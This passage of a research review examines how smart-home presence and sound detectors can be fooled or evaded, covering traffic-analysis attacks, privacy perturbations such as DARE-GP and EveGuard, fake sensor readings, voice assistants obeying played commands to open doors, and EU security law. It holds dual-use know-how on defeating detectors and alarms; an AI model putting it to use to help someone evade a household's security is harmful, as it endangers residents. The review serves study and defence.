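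The comparison between the quiet and the noisy room is the closest to presence detection, although a radio alone could make a room noisy.

The researchers then tested whether a box between the speaker and the internet could disguise the traffic. The box would pad every packet to the same length, vary the timing and send decoy packets. They call this adversarial learning, but they used padding and random noise, not perturbations computed against a model. They simulated the changes by altering the traffic statistics instead of real packets.

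The disguise did not stop a neural network trained on the disguised traffic from identifying the type of request with up to 95% accuracy, and the network exceeded 90% in some of the microphone tests. The box could alter only seven of the 12 statistics without risking disruption to the service, and the network learned to use the other five. Smoothing all 12 cut accuracy on requests to about 40%, but a real device could not do this and keep working. The attacker in this test could train on protected data, which many tests of audio defences do not allow, so the result is good evidence that this disguise would not work for long.

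A neighbour can also observe wireless traffic without joining the home network. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025) describes an experiment with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth receivers in a room next to a flat. The researchers used traffic patterns and signal strength to work out what kinds of devices the flat contained, roughly where they were and when they were active. Phone signals helped fill gaps in the residents' weekly schedules. A follow-up, *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026), used ordinary hardware and simple scripts to deduce work schedules, sleep cycles and the presence of guests.

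*A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) includes a method that exposes household habits even when a VPN adds another layer of encryption to the traffic. *Peek a Boo* reports over 90% accuracy in identifying what devices and their users are doing, and proposes sending fake traffic to hide the real activity.

A burglar who only wants to know whether a house is empty may therefore have no reason to attack its presence detector. The detector's design can still affect how much the network traffic reveals. Chae and Son's device produces the same amount of data every second, whether or not anyone makes a sound, so its encrypted stream should reveal little about activity. Amazon's Guard uploaded audio only after the speaker had detected something, so the timing of an upload could be a clue. Even with a constant stream from the detector, smart lights would still create traffic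 when they responded to someone's arrival.

### Hiding emotion from a smart speaker

Residents can also use perturbations to limit what a device can detect about them. DARE-GP, a system built by Testa and colleagues, tries to hide a speaker's emotions, but not their presence, from a voice assistant while keeping the words clear. It plays a mixture of three tones as the person speaks, and the same mixture works for any command from the people it was made for.

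The software finds the tones by trial and selection. It starts with many random mixtures, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them, and repeats. It scores each mixture as

*fitness = deception × transcription*

The deception score rises as a substitute emotion classifier becomes less confident in the correct emotion, with a bonus each time the classifier picks the wrong emotion. The transcription score falls to zero if the tones change any of the sampled transcripts. A sound loud enough to drown out the words would therefore score zero, even if it hid the emotion well.

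The researchers tested the tones on seven emotion classifiers they had not used when creating the tones. An attempt counted as successful only if the classifier got the emotion wrong and the transcript stayed correct. On audio files, the success rate was 85% for one classifier, 67% to 69% for five others and 30% for the last, which was based on the speech model wav2vec.

They then played recorded speech to two Amazon Echo models while a small loudspeaker touching the device played the tones. The success rate was about 81% when the speech came from 30 centimetres away and 71% from nearly three metres. Alexa got fewer than 2% of the words wrong. When the tones started automatically after the wake word, the success rate was 74%. These tests used Amazon's real microphones and transcription, but not an emotion classifier run by Amazon.

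DARE-GP needs labelled recordings of each household's voices, because tones made for other people did not work well. It was tested on speech from actors performing emotions, which may be easier to recognise or disguise than everyday feelings.

The method's resistance to countermeasures is less certain. Filtering out the tones or resampling the sound lowered the success rate by at most nine percentage points. Testa and colleagues did not test adversarial training, because they assumed that the company would not know the residents' true emotions. But the company could add similar tones to public recordings already labeled with emotions and train on those. It would also receive the same tones after every wake word, which would make them easy to study.

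### Protecting played speech from vibration sensors

Speech from a loudspeaker makes nearby objects vibrate, and radar, light sensors or a phone's accelerometer can pick up those vibrations. An eavesdropper could use them to listen to the other side of a phone call without a microphone. *EveGuard* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) alters the sound before the loudspeaker plays it so that people can still understand it but an eavesdropper can't recover the speech from these sensors.

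Vibration sensors mainly capture low frequencies, to which human hearing is less sensitive, so EveGuard filters the speech slightly and adds a low-frequency perturbation. To compute these changes, the researchers trained one network to imitate a vibration sensor's recordings and used its gradients to train a second network that alters the speech.

The EveGuard paper compares its method with random noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio. The table shows how often the eavesdropper recognised spoken digits and how many words the speech recogniser got wrong.

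| Sensor | Digits, no protection | Digits, random noise | Digits, EveGuard | Word errors, no protection | Word errors, random noise | Word errors, EveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 98% | 94% | 3% | 9% | 13% | 68% |
| Light sensor | 92% | 71% | 3% | 12% | 21% | 73% |
| Accelerometer | 88% | 65% | 1% | 15% | 24% | 89% |

Most of the protection therefore came from how EveGuard computed the changes. Still, a word error rate of 68% leaves about a third of the words correct, which could reveal the topic of a call. People did worse than the speech recogniser. When 24 volunteers listened to the eavesdropped recordings, they reported making out nothing in about 95% of their ratings. They rated the protected speech itself 4.59 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.69 for the original.

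Chang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about EveGuard but not its exact networks. After training on 30 minutes of matched protected and unprotected recordings, the radar attacker still recognised just 9% of digits and got 62% of words wrong. EveGuard varies its perturbations randomly, which makes them harder to learn than DARE-GP's fixed tones.

EveGuard protects only sound from a loudspeaker, not the speech of a person in the room. It also leaves the sound clear to ordinary microphones, so a smart speaker would still pick up the call. A radar might still detect the vibrations, or the person's movement and breathing, even if it could no longer recover the words.

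### Fake readings for a smart-home platform

Many homes send their sensor readings to an online platform that runs rules such as "if the hall sensor detects motion, turn on the light". The platform can also use the readings to work out what residents are doing. In *Activity Recognition Protection for IoT Trigger-Action Platforms*, Aghvamipanah, Amini and colleagues propose PTAP, a system to prevent this. A box in the home adds fake readings to the real ones to mislead the platform's classifier.

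The fake readings could also trigger rules. In the researchers' example, a rule turns off the cooktop if its voltage exceeds 240 volts. The real reading is 238.25, but the box adds a fake one of 240.57. To keep the cooktop on, the box runs its own copy of the rule, predicts the false command and blocks it when it arrives from the platform.

The data covered about 180 hours of one resident's working days in a flat full of sensors. A classifier identified the resident's activity correctly 91% of the time without protection and about 6% of the time with a universal perturbation. The same perturbation reduced the accuracy of three other classifiers from 78–94% to 4–9%.

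However, 6% accuracy does not mean that the activities stayed private. The resident spent 67% of the recorded minutes at a computer in the office, so an attacker who suspected fake data could ignore the sensors, always guess "computing in the office" and be right 67% of the time.

The accuracy figure is also a poor measure of how well a classifier detects presence. Entering and leaving the home made up only 50 of about 10,500 minutes, so a classifier could detect every arrival and departure and still have a low overall score. The researchers suggest that PTAP could hide whether anyone is home, but they did not test this.

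The test of the household rules used a different method from the one that produced the 6% result. Over one day, the test added about 5,100 fake readings to 28,200 real ones. The fake readings triggered 42 false commands, and the box blocked all 42. The universal perturbation adds about 17 times as many fake readings, so it would put a much greater load on the system.

PTAP cannot block commands to outside services, such as an email alert, so it leaves readings linked to those services unchanged. Aghvamipanah and colleagues also acknowledge that a platform with correctly labelled activity data could use adversarial training to significantly weaken the protection.

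*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (September 2026) applies a similar idea to Wi-Fi sensing, which recognises activities from the way bodies alter radio signals. Its method perturbs the part of each transmission that the receiver uses to measure those alterations. The attacker does not need access to the sensing model, because the method designs the perturbation on a substitute model and relies on it also working against the real one. The perturbation must be weak enough not to disrupt the home's own Wi-Fi. Some Echo devices combine Wi-Fi with ultrasound, so hiding from them might take both radio and acoustic perturbations.

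### Robust detectors and people who want to avoid them

If developers train a detector to sense a burglar despite a perturbation, it will also detect a tenant, guest or cleaner who uses the same perturbation to avoid being sensed, because it has no information about why someone altered the sound. Conversely, if someone publishes an effective privacy perturbation, burglars can use it too.

Robustness and privacy conflict only when they concern the same output. A resident may want the burglar alarm to resist attacks but not want the manufacturer to analyse their emotions. Making the presence detector more robust does not make the emotion classifier more robust, so DARE-GP could run alongside a well-protected alarm.

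The best argument for perturbation is that people can use it without anyone's permission. A guest usually cannot change the settings of a host's speaker, and a landlord might control the devices in a rented flat. Unlike a mute button, perturbation can also leave voice commands usable.

But perturbation is not guaranteed to work, and its users get no warning when it fails. Someone playing three tones cannot tell whether the company's newest model is unaffected by them, whereas a mute button usually has a light that confirms it is on. If the company keeps the recordings, it could also reanalyse them years later with a better model. Perturbation can affect other people too. If a tenant makes the detector report an empty home, the heating might turn off while a flatmate is asleep.

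An off switch is more dependable if it physically disconnects the microphone, but it helps only people who are allowed to use it. Turning the microphone off can also reveal information. Ranieri and colleagues could often tell from network traffic whether the microphone was on, so someone watching it might notice that a resident mutes the speaker whenever a particular visitor arrives.

Processing the data inside the home would reduce what the manufacturer learns without making the detector easier to fool. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) describes a home assistant that runs locally and does not share the residents' profiles or the configuration of their home. A presence detector could also keep its embeddings on the device and send only "occupied" or "vacant" to the heating system. However, this does not protect residents from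 a landlord or partner who can read the occupancy history in an app.

For a resident who controls the device, local processing and a real off switch are better than perturbation, and they leave developers free to make the detector robust. For a guest or tenant without that control, a robust detector removes one of the few technical ways to refuse detection. Testa and colleagues mention another, MicShield, which stops a smart speaker from recording anything except commands addressed to it. Adversarial training would not recover sounds that were never recorded, although a detector could treat a blocked microphone as a fault and alert the owner. A switch that guests can reach, with a setting that stops the device from recording their presence, would let them refuse without fooling the detector, but the owner would have to choose such a device unless the law required one.

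## Product documents, incidents and rules

How much owners and lawmakers should worry about a fooled detector depends on what it controls. An error could endanger someone if the detector's output determines whether a garage door opens or whether anyone checks on an elderly parent.

### What each error does in a home

The table ranks four uses by their worst plausible outcome, not by how likely an attack is.

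| Use | False absence | False presence |
|---|---|---|
| Care monitoring | A relative gets a needless alert | A fall goes unnoticed for hours |
| Approving voice commands | The assistant ignores the resident | A played command opens a door or places an order |
| Intruder alerts | A burglar goes unreported | A needless alarm, perhaps with a fine |
| Lights and heating | A dark or cold room | Wasted energy |

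A missed alert in care monitoring can be fatal. Amazon's *Introducing new Alexa features* describes Care Hub, which let relatives ask to be alerted if the device detected no activity by a certain time of day. If such a monitor counted household sounds as activity, a radio on a timer could prevent the alert after the resident had fallen. This is more likely to happen by accident than through an attack, since few attackers would gain from it.

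Using person detection to approve voice commands is riskier than using it for intruder alerts. If the system wrongly detects a person, it could approve a command to unlock the door and let a burglar in. A missed intruder alert only leaves the home as unprotected as it would be without the device.

Guard Plus, the paid version of Amazon's discontinued Guard feature, could play a siren when it detected footsteps or a closing door, according to Amazon Science. Amazon's *Alexa Emergency Assist Support* states that Guard Plus customers were moved automatically to Emergency Assist, which lists no human sounds among those it detects. Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays* also lists only smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass, so a burglar has no need to hide footsteps from either company's feature.

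Some owners may use presence sensing as a burglar alarm. Tom's Guide's *Your Amazon Echo is also a motion detection security device* shows readers how to make an Echo notify their phone and tell the intruder to leave when its ultrasound detects someone during working hours. The article compares the result to a traditional security system. Amazon more cautiously says that Alexa takes motion to mean someone "might be in the room".

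False presence matters for intruder alerts because it makes residents trust the alerts less. Suppose a device raises one false alert a month and the home has one break-in every 20 years. Even if the device detects the break-in, only one alert in 241 is real. An attacker could cause extra false alerts for a few weeks, until the resident turned the feature off.

False alerts can also cost money when a company monitors the alarm. Under Ring's terms for professional monitoring (Ring, 2025), the company may try to verify an alert before requesting help, and the customer pays any fines for false alarms. Ring also warns that some police forces want audio, video or human verification of a crime in progress before they send an officer.

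### What the makers promise

The makers' documents advise against relying on sound detection for safety. Amazon states that Emergency Assist is not a professional monitoring service and that its alerts are for information only. Google writes that sound detection does not replace an alarm system and cannot contact the emergency services for the owner. Apple's *Get alerts for smoke and carbon monoxide detectors* tells owners of its HomePod speaker not to rely on the feature in an emergency or where they could be harmed.

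Ring says the glass-break sensor for its alarm system sets off the alarm if the system is armed. But it does not guarantee that its products will detect every emergency, and it tells customers to buy insurance. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) do not guarantee that Alexa is accurate or reliable, and they generally cap Amazon's liability at $50.

Companies write such warnings partly to limit their liability, so the warnings are poor evidence of how often the products fail. How the alerts work is more informative. Amazon and Google both record the sound that triggered an alert so that the owner can listen to it. The recording can help the owner recognise a false alarm, such as a dropped plate, but it doesn't help with a missed sound, because the device then sends no alert.

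Google's *Troubleshoot sound detection for speakers and displays* states that sound detection stops working while the speaker is playing audio, including music or a weather update. This is a simpler weakness than any in the research on perturbations, because anyone who can start a long playlist on the speaker can turn off its glass-break detection.

### Assistants that obeyed an empty room

Lei, Tu and colleagues showed in *The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants* (2018) why a device might need to know whether anyone is present before it obeys a command. They tested Amazon's Alexa and Google Home, and report mainly the Alexa results. An Echo Dot accepted commands from people of different ages and from computers, phones and music players. It accepted them whether or not anyone was in the room, as long as the sound reached it at 60 dB or more, roughly the level of speech.

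The attacker did not have to enter the home, because a Bluetooth speaker or smart television already inside could play the command. Lei and colleagues describe two possible crimes. The assistant could open a garage door for a burglar, or it could order goods for a thief to collect from the doorstep.

VSButton, a defense against spoken-command attacks on home voice assistants, is based on the reasoning that these attacks mostly happen when residents are out, since anyone at home would hear the command. It keeps the assistant's microphone off until it detects movement indoors, then turns it on for a period such as one minute. A resident might have to wave a hand before speaking.

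VSButton detects movement from changes in the Wi-Fi signal between the router and the assistant. The software measures how unusual each new reading is:

*D = √((r − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − m))*

Here *r* is the latest reading, *m* the running average of earlier ones, and *S* a matrix describing how the readings normally vary. Walls weaken the signal, so movement outside should give a lower *D* than movement inside. The software reports movement after ten consecutive readings above a threshold, which take a twentieth of a second.

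Six volunteers waved, stood up and sat down, and jumped, inside and outside two laboratory rooms. The table gives the extreme values of *D*.

| Room | Weakest indoor movement | Strongest outdoor movement | No movement, highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden walls, router beside a wall | 0.191 | 0.373 | 0.028 |
| Wooden walls, router away from the walls | 0.312 | 0.241 | 0.028 |
| Brick walls, router away from the walls | 0.147 | 0.042 | 0.028 |

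With the router beside a wooden wall, no threshold could separate indoor from outdoor movement, because someone jumping just outside scored higher than someone waving inside. Moving the router solved this, but the published rule for choosing the threshold does not work in the wooden room. It sets the threshold at half the difference between the weakest indoor and strongest outdoor values, about 0.036, but every kind of outdoor movement tested there, even a wave, reached at least 0.041. Lei and colleagues presumably meant the midpoint between the two values, 0.277, which would have separated indoor from outdoor movement.

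The prototype also did not distinguish pets from people, so a cat could turn on the microphone in an empty home. If the cat's movements kept the microphone on 10% of the time, a compromised television that played a command at 22 independent random moments would have a 90% chance of playing it at least once while the microphone was on.

### Why the check makes a presence detector worth fooling

Such a check makes it harder for an attacker to open the door, because they must fake a person's presence as well as give a command that the assistant accepts. But it also gives burglars a reason to develop ways to fake presence. Without the check, these methods would have little value to them, since a false presence might only leave a lamp on. EchoSafe, the sonar check on voice commands, creates the same incentive.

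A passive human-sound detector would be useless for this purpose because the command the attacker plays is human speech, which the detector would correctly classify as a human sound and approve. With ultrasound or Wi-Fi, the attacker must at least deceive the sensor separately, unless a pet or a robot vacuum cleaner provides the movement.

A presence check doesn't help when someone is at home but asleep or wearing headphones. It would also stop a guest who hides from presence sensing for privacy from using voice commands, and a resident whose commands the assistant often ignored would probably turn the check off. Edu and colleagues criticise one presence-based proposal for supporting too few of the ways people use these assistants.

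Under Amazon's 2026 terms, voice purchasing is on by default, but customers can require a spoken confirmation code. An attacker who fools a presence detector would still need that code to make a voice purchase.

### Accidents, attacks and easier methods

Manufacturers' support pages describe several accidental errors. Amazon advises owners of Astro, its home robot, to keep it at least 15 feet from Ring's motion detectors because it can set off the alarm. This is a case of a household machine being mistaken for a person, although the detectors do not use sound. Google warns that its speakers may mistake a dropped plate for a broken window, or a reversing lorry for a smoke alarm. Lei and colleagues also mention a television programme about an Echo that ordered dolls' houses on its own.

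Deliberate attacks would be much harder to document. A device that misses a burglar keeps no recording of the sound it missed, and the victim may assume the device was just unreliable. Police investigating a burglary have little reason to ask whether someone computed a sound to fool a smart speaker. If each successful attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 61% chance that none of 50 successful attacks did.

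A lack of reports would not show that nobody attacks these devices, but it would not be a reason to suspect hidden attacks either, because burglars have easier methods. Google's troubleshooting page states that its speakers need mains power to work and Wi-Fi to send a notification. A burglar could stop every alert by cutting the power or jamming the Wi-Fi, without knowing anything about the model.

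A dedicated alarm sensor is somewhat harder to disable this way. Ring's glass-break sensor runs on batteries and contacts its base station by Z-Wave, a separate radio system, so losing mains power or the home Wi-Fi would not stop the sensor itself from working. The alarm must still send a message out of the house for anyone elsewhere to respond.

Many burglars could also ignore the device. In the Nest experiment, the speakers detected a third of real glass breakages without added noise. If a resident acted on half of the alerts in time, one breakage in six would lead to a call for help. A perfect attack on the classifier would remove only that risk to the burglar, who might be gone before anyone arrived even after a call.

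The main advantage of a perturbation is that the speaker still seems to work after missing a sound, whereas a power cut takes it offline, which the owner may notice. This matters more to someone who wants to enter repeatedly without being discovered, such as a stalker or a former partner, than to a burglar who needs only ten minutes.

### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), is the EU's main law on the security of connected products. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but most of its product rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gives 11 December 2027 as the date of full application.

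Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the deadlines. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For an incident, it is due within one month.

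This duty also covers products already in people's homes, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. But the design rules will generally cover a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies it afterwards, so they might never apply to a smart speaker bought this month.

Reporting could eventually provide some evidence about real attacks, but only about those that manufacturers discover. The law does not require them to search all their old products for weaknesses. It is unclear whether a regulator would treat a sound that fools a classifier as an exploited vulnerability or as an ordinary detection error.

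The Act places general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, and smart-home products with security functions, including locks and alarm systems, in a stricter category (European Union, 2024, Annex III). According to the Act's introductory recitals, they are there because a failure in such products can seriously harm people's health, security or safety. Makers of the security products must either apply a harmonised standard (one officially recognised under the law) or have an independent body examine the product, as Security World Market's *Euralarm paper urges clarity on security products in new EU cyber act* reports.

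*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (European Commission, 2025) categorises products by their core function. An Amazon Echo would probably count as a virtual assistant, and an alarm as a security product. A simple occupancy sensor for lights might fall into neither category, although an attacker could fool it in the same way.

The Act requires regular security testing, but its general requirements do not mention adversarial examples. The relevant detailed standard, EN 304632, could fill that gap by requiring makers to test alarms with adversarial sounds. DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home products with security functionalities* records that the German project for this standard began only in August 2026.

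Since August 2025, security rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive have required makers of internet-connected radio devices to protect networks and personal data, and to guard against fraud if the device handles payments. These rules set no limit on how easily a sound may fool a classifier.

EU data protection law exempts purely household activities, but not a manufacturer that processes household recordings for its own purposes. Ring (2025) makes its users responsible for any consent or notice that the law requires when their devices record other people. These rules govern what happens to the recordings, and wrongly reporting that no one is present does not in itself expose anyone's data.

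The European intruder-alarm standard EN 50131 uses "masking" to mean blocking a sensor, for example by covering it, rather than drowning out a sound. Movement detectors at the standard's two highest security grades must be able to detect such blocking. An equivalent rule for microphones could require an alarm to report a fault when continuous noise stops it from detecting quiet sounds.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring protection against adversarial perturbations. Article 15 lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must withstand, where appropriate, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include detecting whether someone is at home. An alarm might still count as high-risk if its detector were a safety component and the law required an independent assessment of the product. None of these rules expressly requires the maker of an ordinary speaker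 that switches the lights to test its presence detection against adversarial sound.
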